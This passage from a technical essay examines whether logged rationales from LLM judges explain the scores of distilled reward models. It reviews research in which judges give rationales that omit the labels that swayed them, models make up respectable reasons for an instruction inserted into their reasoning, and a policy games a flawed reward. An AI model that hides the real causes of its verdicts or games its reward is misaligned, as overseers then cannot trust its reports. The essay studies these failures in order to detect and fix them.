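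Chance can have a similar effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Some of those responses must have been almost equal in quality, but models from other seeds also gave a model's highest-scoring responses significantly lower scores than it did.

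Features in real data are rarely tied together as completely as accuracy and length are in the example. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) labelled pairs with a fixed formula that combined truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. At a correlation of 0.9, the reward model was right on 67.6% of new pairs of the same kind, but on only 57.8% of pairs where the two qualities favoured different responses. With no correlation in training, it was right on 69.3% and 64.5%, respectively. Unless the correlation is perfect, enough data can in principle separate the two effects. The actual correlation in the public dataset they used was 0.63.

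An auditor can still use the log to measure how often accuracy and length went together, because it contains the responses as well as the rationales. If they almost always did, the labels gave the student little basis for distinguishing the two, and the auditor knows to test the student on pairs where they conflict.

### Whether an auditor needs reasons at all

Some philosophers would say that the auditor is asking for too much. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that people are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if they can't trace how it was produced. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, including performance tests, sound construction methods and expert scrutiny. Scientists trust microscopes on similar grounds. Huang and Grote report a related argument that developers establish reliability by testing a model on data similar to what it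 will handle in use, and that such a test is just as informative when the model is opaque.

This position suits reward models rather well. A training run can produce millions of rewards, and a person could read only a small sample of the reasons for them. Giving up reasons may also improve accuracy, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning models. The European Commission's *Annex 12* also requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the type and provenance of their training data.

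An auditor can detect the student that rewards length by testing it, even without a rationale. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a reward model's confidence in its preferences falls when the data is changed in realistic ways, and whether the loss is statistically significant. If an auditor padded the inaccurate responses in the example until they were one unit longer than the accurate ones, the (0, 2) student's confidence in the right answer would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

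But someone has to think of testing length, because all three students would pass a test on ordinary held-out data from the same source as the training pairs. Durán himself warns against equating accuracy with reliability. He cites a neural network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%, and argues that such a figure doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. In reward learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that had high test accuracy on three benchmark tasks but produced poor policies. Evidence of reliability also becomes outdated as the policy's responses move away from those on which developers tested the student.

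Good tests and good provenance may well be enough for deciding whether to use a reward model, provided that the developer keeps repeating the tests during training. An auditor investigating a policy that already flatters its users has to ask about particular rewards, but can still get a causal answer without the archive by editing the flattery out of some responses and scoring them again.

The archive can then help locate the fault. If the judge's rationales praised responses for agreeing with the user, the developer probably needs to fix the judge or its instructions and relabel the data. If the rationales criticized flattery, the student more likely learned to reward flattery from something that correlated with it in the training pairs, and needs new pairs that separate the two. This use of the archive depends on the rationales being faithful to the judge's verdicts, but not on the student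 sharing the judge's reasons.

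## Whether the judge's written reasons explain its own verdicts

The archive can explain a student's rewards only if the judge's rationales are faithful, meaning they state what produced the judge's verdicts. A rationale can be faithful even if the reason it reports is foolish, so being accurate and persuasive doesn't make it faithful.

An auditor can't tell from reading a rationale whether it explains the verdict. Without access to the model's internal computation, the auditor has to change one part of the input, run the judge again and see whether the verdict changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds one factor to the prompt and defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions the factor when it changed the decision and omits it when it didn't. For example, if adding a note that a chef wrote response B flips the verdict from A to B, but the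 new rationale only praises B's thoroughness, the rationale is unfaithful. Each test covers only the factor that was changed, so a judge that passes when the factor is the writer's profession could still fail when it is the response's length.

### Labels that move the verdict

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this kind of test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and attached invented labels about each text's date, source or author. They then swapped the labels and left the texts alone. The verdict shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first response, in percentage points. Some results for the factual questions:

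| Judge and label | Verdict shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date (1950 or 2025) | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |
| GPT-4o, author's gender | 2 points | 0% |

The date labels influenced GPT-4o's verdicts, but its rationales never mentioned them, as was usual for labels with a strong effect. Qwen3-235B also made the opposite error, often mentioning ethnicity when the label barely affected its choices. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points towards texts labelled as recent, and its rationales never mentioned the date. Across all labels and judges, verdicts shifted more on the stories than on the factual questions (an average of 23 points against 18), and rationales mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). Reward models are mostly used for tasks with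 no checkable answer, which the stories resemble more closely than the factual questions do.

These judges are much weaker than today's best, and a judge that labels training data is seldom given a note about the author. But it always sees a response's length and confidence, and a later experiment varied those too.

### The same summaries under five conditions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a new set of 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges compared the summaries under five conditions:

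- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the label of a language model, and summary 2 that of older software that extracts sentences from the document. (For the paraphrases this is true in name only.)
- **Flip:** the same labels, inverted.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under the inverted labels, then sees the correct ones and decides again.

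The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 under a plain prompt and how often it changed its verdict after the reveal.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
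| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Without labels, the judges split about evenly and never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. The Truth labels raised the share of verdicts for summary 1 by 29 to 49 percentage points. The texts had not changed, so their content can't explain the difference.

The Flip results are harder to interpret. All five judges favoured summary 1 more than they had without labels, although a judge that trusted the labels should have switched to summary 2. The paper contradicts itself on this, describing strong anchoring in one passage and almost none in another. Perhaps the presence of labels pushes these judges towards one option, regardless of what the labels are. Mistral preferred summary 1 every time under both sets of labels and still changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal, so a correction, which like the labels is not part of the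 summaries, may itself prompt a change of verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues measured the explanations separately, using only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same as in the Blind condition. One measure is the distance between the explanations written with and without labels:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{labels}}, e_{\text{blind}})}{2}$$

Here each e is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The reported average is 0.75 to 0.81. That would require a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which is strange for two paragraphs about the same summaries, so the figure is somewhat doubtful. The other measure is the share of explanations whose wording leans towards the label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, but at most 0.10 for the other three models, even though the labels had shifted their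 verdicts too.

These measures test stability, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. If a judge wrote that it preferred a summary because a language model had produced it, the explanation would be faithful, but the measures would still count it as swayed by the label. Tapwal and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

Padding one summary with redundant text is closer to what happens in reward data. Under the plain prompt, this moved verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 points, and 30% to 55% of explanations cited the padding's apparent merits. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone moved verdicts by about as much.

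### Locking the evidence before scoring

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to have the judge consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the Blind condition, this judge correctly called 71% to 84% of pairs ties. But the Truth labels raised its preference for summary 1 by 55 to 71 points, more than they did under the plain prompt. The printed prompt still puts the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the problem.

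In the other remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict. This judge declared ties on 82% to 94% of Blind pairs, and the labels barely changed its counts. After the reveal, it changed 5% to 22% of its verdicts. Padding moved its verdicts by 2 points at most, though 15% to 26% of its explanations still echoed the padding.

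Part of this robustness comes from abstaining, because a judge that calls nearly every pair a tie has few preferences left to shift. A tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, but a developer who wants preference labels needs pairs with a winner, and the equal pairs don't test how well locking works on those. The study covers only small judges and one task, and reports no confidence intervals. Even so, locking adds little enough overhead to be worth trying when labelling data, and it would produce a more useful log, with a quoted passage for every score.

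### Reasons written before the verdict

Marioriyad's judges, and Tapwal's under the plain prompt, gave their verdicts before explaining them, so the explanations could not have influenced the verdicts. Google's judge in the earlier summarisation recipe wrote its rationale first. The model then computed its verdict from text that included the rationale, so the rationale may well have been one of the verdict's causes.

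Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that the text of a model's reasoning can have a large effect on its answer. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, with either a plausible excuse or an absurd one (hatred of humans). The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to between 26% and 44% for DeepSeek-R1, and to between 7% and 14% for two Qwen models. However, an explicit order to omit something is a stronger push than a judge's ordinary remark about clarity.

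The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Depending on the model, they disclosed the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases when it was the absurd excuse, and in 14% to 71% when it was the plausible one. Otherwise they usually made up a respectable reason, such as covering more fields. An archive should therefore store the reasoning that preceded the verdict, because an explanation requested afterwards can omit a reason that the original trace states explicitly.

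Reasoning written before a verdict can still omit factors that influenced the verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its chain of thought. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found known effects of gender and race in hiring, and new effects of factors such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. Putting the rationale first in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the reasons come first, since one of the rationales Google printed opens with the verdict.

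A rationale can also help cause the verdict and still omit an earlier cause. Suppose padding leads a judge to write that response B is "more thorough", and those words then lead it to choose B. Deleting either the phrase or the padding might change the verdict, but the log records only the phrase. The rationale is therefore reasonable evidence that the stated reason played some part, but its omission of length is very weak evidence that length played none.

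### Training that rewards only the right verdict

Ordinary judge training does little to tie reasons to verdicts. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual reinforcement learning gives every token of a judge's output the same credit, based only on whether the final verdict was right. Suppose a judge writes three assessments of the egg pair. One picks A for its cooking time, another picks A because it is short, and the last picks B. The two correct verdicts each get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The average is 0.67, so the advantages are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. Training therefore reinforces the remark about brevity as much as the one about cooking time.

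Bad reasoning also reaches the right answer more often in choosing between two responses than in mathematics, because a guess between two responses is right half the time, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH*, while a confused proof rarely gives the right number. Fitting a teacher directly to human ratings can also weaken the link between its reasoning and its scores. *Z-Reward* gives this explanation for the weak link in its own teacher.

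Several groups have measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, using reference reasons from people or a stronger model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons. Among their correct verdicts, 59% of one judge's rationales missed the reference reasons, against 40% of the other's. A policy trained with the first judge's rewards collapsed in quality while its reward kept rising, and one trained with the second kept improving. Because two judges differ in many ways, this is at best suggestive evidence that the rationales explain the difference. The best models had much lower mismatch rates, such as 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 5.6% is less informative, because the same model prepared the references and graded the matches.

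The remedy in *R-Align* is to reward the judge only if the verdict is right and the rationale matches the reference. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, go further and prescribe an order of work. The judge lists the differences between two responses, sets aside immaterial ones such as length, turns the rest into criteria, and applies them before giving a verdict. Its reward is the product of two terms, one for a correct verdict and one for how many of the reference differences it found. The share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons changed as follows:

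| Judge | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarding the verdict only | Rewarding the reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Align*, 8 billion parameters | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| *R-Align*, 14 billion parameters | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| *RIGHTDIFF* | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

The two papers grade matches differently, so comparisons are useful mainly within a row. In *RIGHTDIFF*, training on verdicts alone doubled the mismatches while accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

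Human critiques are expensive to collect, so Li and colleagues train a checker on 12,000 pairs that have them. The checker learns to list the points a good critique should cover and to mark each one as matched, missing or wrong. It then also grades critiques on 48,000 pairs that have only a preference label. The judge gets a reward for its critique only when its verdict is right. With this method, a 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when only verdicts were rewarded. Removing the critique reward raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

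Hong and colleagues show a copy of the judge the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason. They then train the original judge, which never sees the reason, to match the copy's token probabilities. The passages in which the judge names and defines its criteria make up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the training signal. In subjective categories such as chat and factuality, this method raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points over training on verdicts alone, but the larger judge did slightly worse on one mathematics test.

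All these methods reward a judge for writing the reasons that a person or a stronger model would give. That probably improves its verdicts, and may make its rationales more faithful if the verdicts follow from them. But a judge could learn to write the expected reasons while response length still sways its verdicts, and a score for matching reference reasons would not reveal this, so the trained judges still need the label-swapping and padding tests.

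### Whether another model could check the log

An archive may hold hundreds of thousands of rationales, so a developer would want a model to check them. A model that can see the responses could catch rationales that plainly misread them, and models are consistent at comparing a rationale with a list of human reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two different models did this matching, and the scores they gave a range of judges were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). In one of the paper's examples, o3 and o3-mini chose the same advertising copy, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and praised emoji and layout instead. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of human reasons overall.

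Asking a checker only whether the reasons are correct seems much less useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of why a rule system had denied requests, such as applications for public housing. Because the rules are exact, a program can determine which ones caused each denial. Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations written by 20 language models. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5.

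Most of the explanations did name a real cause, so high ratings are not a problem in themselves, but the ratings barely distinguished these explanations from the ones that didn't. Given one of each, a judge would rate the correct one higher only 54% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. The judges did better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. On the same measure, GPT-6 Luna scored 97% at distinguishing advice that could work from advice that couldn't, and Gemma-4-31B scored 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67%.

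A checker for a preference log would also read a case, a decision and a plausible explanation, but its job would be harder in two ways. First, no written rules determine what moved a preference judge, as the benefit rules determine the real reasons in Arunkumar's study, so checkers can't be tested against known answers. Second, the models in that study were explaining a decision made by the rule system, whereas a preference judge's rationale may have helped to cause its own verdict. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often judges' rationales are faithful, but it is a reason to be cautious about approving them by reading. *C2-Faith* (2026) adds that the ranking of model judges depends on the task, so a model that is good at detecting faulty steps in reasoning may not be the best at noticing missing ones.

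The more successful question can be asked of a judge. A checker could predict whether the judge would switch to egg response B if B recommended six minutes instead of eleven, and the developer could then make the edit and run the judge to check. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates much of this work, using a language model to propose factors to vary and statistical tests to identify those that matter. A developer can run such tests on a sample of the log. Marioriyad and colleagues needed only 200 verdicts per kind of label and dataset, which was enough to detect a shift of 30 points but not one of 3. The tests require the original judge, so the developer has to keep its exact version and instructions as well as its rationales.

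## Whether the student scores for the judge's reasons

Even if every rationale in the archive is faithful, the student may score responses for other reasons, because it learned only from the verdicts. This is easiest to detect when the student's verdicts also differ from the judge's. The verdicts differed a great deal in experiments that Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026.

### A student that rewards style

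The researchers took 10,000 instructions from a public preference dataset and had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer them. A teacher, either GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-14B, then rated two answers to each instruction on a scale of 1 to 10. The plain student, built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained only on which answer the teacher rated higher. The teacher's prompt forbade any explanation, so a log of this run would contain no rationales, but the experiment shows how closely a student's judgments follow its teacher's.

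On RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known winners, GPT-4o picked the winner 82.4% of the time and its plain student 70.3%. Results on another test, RM-Bench, make it unlikely that this gap exists only because the student, a small model, is worse at finding the same qualities its teacher looks for.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, started with a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into its own correct answers. They then produced each answer in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

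- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Easy:** the correct answer has the richer style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the richer style.

For the factual questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400. Even a small addition can raise a score. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false sentence's score to 4.66.

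Zhou's plain student was right on 91.9% of easy comparisons, 62.3% of normal ones and 13.6% of hard ones. GPT-4o scored 83.8%, 70.9% and 48.2%. A student that couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and had no other preference, would score about 50% on all three. Zhou's student picked the incorrect answer in 86% of hard comparisons, so it must systematically prefer something those answers have more of, possibly length or formatting, which the test varies.

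A rough calculation shows how strong this preference is. Suppose style alone decides a fraction f of the comparisons, and the student judges the rest on correctness with accuracy a. Then

$$\text{easy} = f + (1-f)\,a, \qquad \text{hard} = (1-f)\,a$$

and f is the difference between the two scores. For the student, f is 0.78 and a is 0.136/0.22, or about 0.63, which is close to its actual accuracy on normal comparisons. For GPT-4o, f is 0.36. So the teacher is swayed by style as well, but the student more than twice as much. The two must also disagree on at least 34.6% of the hard comparisons, the difference between their scores.

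This preference seems to come largely from the training pairs. The four models that wrote the answers differed in ability, and the better ones may well have written longer and tidier answers, in which case style would have predicted many of the teacher's verdicts. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on hard comparisons when trained on the dataset's original responses and labels. That is far above 13.6%, though still below chance, as was the 46.6% that Liu and colleagues reported for a leading reward model in 2024.

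A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 cases in which the wrong response has a feature that tends to mislead judges, such as greater length, impressive figures, or a summary of a text that the user never supplied. The plain student of GPT-4o got 24 of the 80 right (30.0%), including only 1 of the 17 cases about length.

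In Zhou's detailed results, GPT-4o scores 70.0% and Qwen3-14B scores 75.0%, and both totals agree with the scores for each type of case. Park and colleagues reported 86.9% for GPT-4o, so the figure probably depends on the prompt or scoring method. Even at 70.0%, GPT-4o, the teacher, is 40 points ahead of its student.

### Pairs that differ only in what matters

Zhou and colleagues' remedy starts with better pairs. The teacher receives the losing answer alongside an answer of its own, writes down what is wrong with the losing one, and corrects it with as few changes as possible. In their example, the user asks how to get the last element of a Python list. The losing answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element. The corrected answer is identical except that it recommends L[-1], so length and formatting can't explain why it is better.

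Each edited pair therefore comes with a written diagnosis of a fault and a change meant to repair it. This is a better record than an ordinary rationale, because an auditor can compare the two texts and check whether they differ as described. The student still doesn't see the diagnosis.

The method also replaces hard labels with the squared-error margin loss described earlier, so the student learns to reproduce the gap between the teacher's two scores. The teacher often gave two nearly identical answers the same score, so when it scored the edited answers, the researchers included the losing answer's score and the whole editing conversation in the prompt. They kept only edited pairs with a score gap of more than 3 points and trained the student on these together with the original pairs.

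The last component, a generative regulariser, keeps the student's next-token layer and trains it to predict the teacher's own answers while the student learns to score. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where the second term is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. The purpose is to stop the network from losing its general grasp of language as it specialises in scoring.

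The table compares this method, built up one component at a time, with other ways of training the same student from GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

| Model | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 82.4 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Student trained on hard labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| On soft labels | 71.6 | 89.3 | 58.8 | 22.2 |
| On absolute ratings | 74.5 | 90.2 | 59.8 | 17.1 |
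| On score margins | 72.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| On score margins, with edited pairs | 76.8 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| The same, with the regulariser | 79.5 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Student that reads the teacher's critiques (SynRM) | 75.4 | 91.0 | 66.2 | 25.1 |
| Student that writes its own critiques (CLoud) | 64.2 | 87.1 | 59.2 | 18.9 |

More informative labels, such as soft labels, absolute ratings and score margins, did little on their own and left the student far below chance on hard comparisons. Adding the edited pairs raised its hard score by 15.6 points and lowered its easy score by 11.1, while its normal score barely moved. The student got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in the same style, but it relied on style much less. The edited pairs also enlarged the training set, but more data of the old kind probably would not have lowered the easy score.

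The regulariser improved the RewardBench and normal scores. Its effect on the student's reliance on style is less clear, since the difference between easy and hard scores widened with GPT-4o as the teacher but narrowed with Qwen3-14B. The complete method raised the EvalBiasBench score from 30.0% to 57.5% with GPT-4o and from 47.5% to 63.8% with Qwen3-14B.

It also produced better policies. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-adjusted chat test, rose from 17.9% to 20.1%. Yet the improved student of GPT-4o still preferred the incorrect answer in about two-thirds of hard comparisons.

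The last two rows are the most direct test of whether giving a student the teacher's reasons helps. SynRM attaches a paragraph of the teacher's criticism to every response. This improved every score except the easy one, which fell slightly. But the student needs a new critique for each response it scores, so the developer would have to keep running the judge. CLoud trains the student to write critiques like the teacher's and has it write one before each score. On RewardBench, it did worse than the student trained only on hard labels. Training on the teacher's reasons was no substitute for better pairs, at least with a 3-billion-parameter student and 10,000 instructions.

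### What the student brings from its base model

A student can also have preferences that come from neither the labels nor the pairs. Christian and colleagues found such preferences in Llama and Gemma reward models that they trained on identical data, as part of a wider study also published in January 2026.

The study began with ten leading open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. It used exhaustive token search, in which researchers ask a question that a single word can answer, have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, and rank the results. This is guaranteed to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In an earlier search, researchers asked what the greatest thing ever is. A Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained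 on the same preferences, ranked "Freedom" first.

To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, "agency" (individual goals, with words such as freedom and success) and "communion" (relationships, with words such as love and friendship). They scored the lists' nouns as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed.

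The differences were medium-sized and extended to the top of the rankings. For Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so communion words still outnumbered agency words, but by less.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words before any reward training. They also compared the two families across their shared vocabulary, giving each token the score

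$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The second factor shows which model favours the token, and the first gives little weight to tokens that neither model would use. For example, if Gemma gave "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gave it 0.2, the score would be 0.4 × (−1.10), or −0.44. Across all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models may not solve the problem.

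The controlled experiments tested how well preference training removes such differences in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Besides the runs on 77,000 pairs described earlier, the researchers trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The amount of data mattered more than its source, which had little effect, so the researchers estimated that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

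That figure is not a general threshold. In a further experiment, reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma ones, and the gap between them and the others had not closed after 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also examined another group's Llama- and Gemma-based models, which were trained with a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. These still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. The researchers suspect the regulariser helps preserve the bias but did not test this separately.

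Zhou's students were built on the same Qwen model and trained on far fewer pairs, so they very likely share its preference for communion, although nobody seems to have checked. Their regulariser may help preserve that preference, or may weaken it by training the students on the teacher's answers.

Part of a student's scoring therefore comes from its base model, and the judge's rationales can't describe that part. For example, if a user asks whether to take a job abroad, a Llama student might lean towards a response that stresses independence, and a Gemma student towards one that stresses staying close to family, whatever reason the judge gave for its preference. The size of the effect for full-length responses is uncertain because the study mostly scored single words, though the earlier token search found similar patterns in answers a few tokens long.

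### Students that do not match their teachers

Researchers had found in other fields that a distilled model can perform well without copying its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy on new data from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. (This differs from the faithfulness of a rationale.) A student could almost perfectly copy a small network that recognised handwritten digits, with over 99% agreement. With a larger network that sorted photos into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture and could in principle have matched its teacher exactly.

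In another experiment the teacher was a group of five networks, and the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement with it. Students trained on a separate teacher's outputs often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from the models being right about the same images, rather than from students copying their teacher.

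*Z-Reward* says that its student has internalised the teacher's reasoning, and its main evidence is that the two are almost equally accurate. But a student can be accurate without having learned much from its particular teacher.

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for low fidelity. Either the training data didn't distinguish a faithful copy from other solutions, or training failed to find the faithful copy. More varied data helped a little, but the failure in training was the larger problem. In a simplified experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of its own training data after 300 passes, and on 83% after 5,000. It came close to 100% only when its starting weights were already partway towards the teacher's final ones.

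These experiments are old and mostly concern images, and choosing between two responses is much simpler than choosing among 100 classes, so the percentages don't carry over to reward models. Later work supports the general finding, though. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students that benefit more from distillation also tend to agree more with their teachers, but the agreement never reaches 100%.

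*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language-model students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smaller ones by up to 10% on average. In mathematics, however, a student's performance had no significant correlation with how often it gave the teacher's answers, and students that did well didn't always follow the teacher's reasoning. The study measured how closely they followed it by overlap in wording, which is a crude test because the same argument can be made in different words. A scalar student writes no reasoning, so it can't be tested this way.

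One of Zhou's results fits this pattern. IFBench tests whether a reward model detects responses that break the user's instructions. The improved student of GPT-4o scored 57.9% on it, compared with 50.8% for GPT-4o itself, so the student did not exactly reproduce its teacher's judgments.

Other researchers have tried to pass on the reasons directly. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, worked with image classifiers, whose explanations are maps of the regions that contributed most to a decision. They added a second term to the usual distillation loss:

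$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

The first term makes the student match the teacher's probabilities. In the second, E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's explanation maps for the same image, sim measures their similarity, and λ sets the term's weight. When the student had 50 training images per class, the added term raised its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%.

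Their most relevant experiment used images in which the background was almost enough to identify the class. The teacher had learned to ignore the background, but a student trained on these images could match its answers by relying on the background instead. The researchers then tested the students on images with that link reversed, much as hard comparisons in RM-Bench set style against correctness. Students trained to match the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs did significantly better.

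The method also worked with explanations that the researchers computed once and stored, which is encouraging for anyone with an archive of explanations. But those explanations came from the teacher's internal computation and had the same form for both models. A judge's written rationale has no counterpart in a scalar student, so a developer can't use it in this loss and would need a comparable measurement for both models, such as how much each word of a response contributed to the score.

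### What better pairs would require

A defender of the archive could reply that the plain student failed because its training pairs left it several ways to match the labels. If the pairs ruled out every reason but the teacher's, a student that matched the labels would have to use that reason too. Zhou's edited pairs suggest that this partly works.

To work fully, it would need both the right pairs and informative labels. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, a pair that differs by one unit in both, with a score margin of 2, establishes only that the two weights add up to 2. An edited pair that differs by one unit in accuracy alone, also with a margin of 2, establishes that accuracy has a weight of 2, so length must have a weight of 0. The edited pair by itself would leave the weight for length open. Hard labels would leave it open even with both pairs, because weights of 1 for accuracy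 and 5 for length would pick the same winners. Real networks respond to many more features and combine them in complicated ways, so they need far more pairs.

The teacher's margins must also be consistent. Zhou and colleagues obtained usable margins for nearly identical answers by showing the teacher the original score and its own corrections. That may inflate the margins on the edited pairs, which would distort what the student learns about everything else.

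Another approach is to make pairs in which the misleading feature favours the wrong response. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a chosen bias, but struggled to get convincing ones. They had more success asking for particular kinds of error, or using a strong model's good answer to a slightly different question. They discarded about 60% of the results as unsuitable or too easy, which left 8,504 pairs. Adding these to the training data substantially improved a reward model on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench.

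With either approach, the developer has to know which features to control. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many existing remedies for such shortcuts rely on fixed rules or features chosen in advance, and calls for methods that adapt to the model during training. Developers now know to control for length and formatting, but few would have thought to balance their pairs between freedom and love. The labels can't correct a preference like this, which the student inherited from its base model, if the training pairs never separate it from the judge's reasons.

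## Whether the logs cover the responses that reinforcement learning produces

The third premise of the argument from the archive is that the logged cases cover the new responses that the student scores during reinforcement learning. An old rationale can apply to a new response if that response resembles the logged one in the ways that matter for the score. But every update shifts the policy's responses towards whatever the student scores highly.

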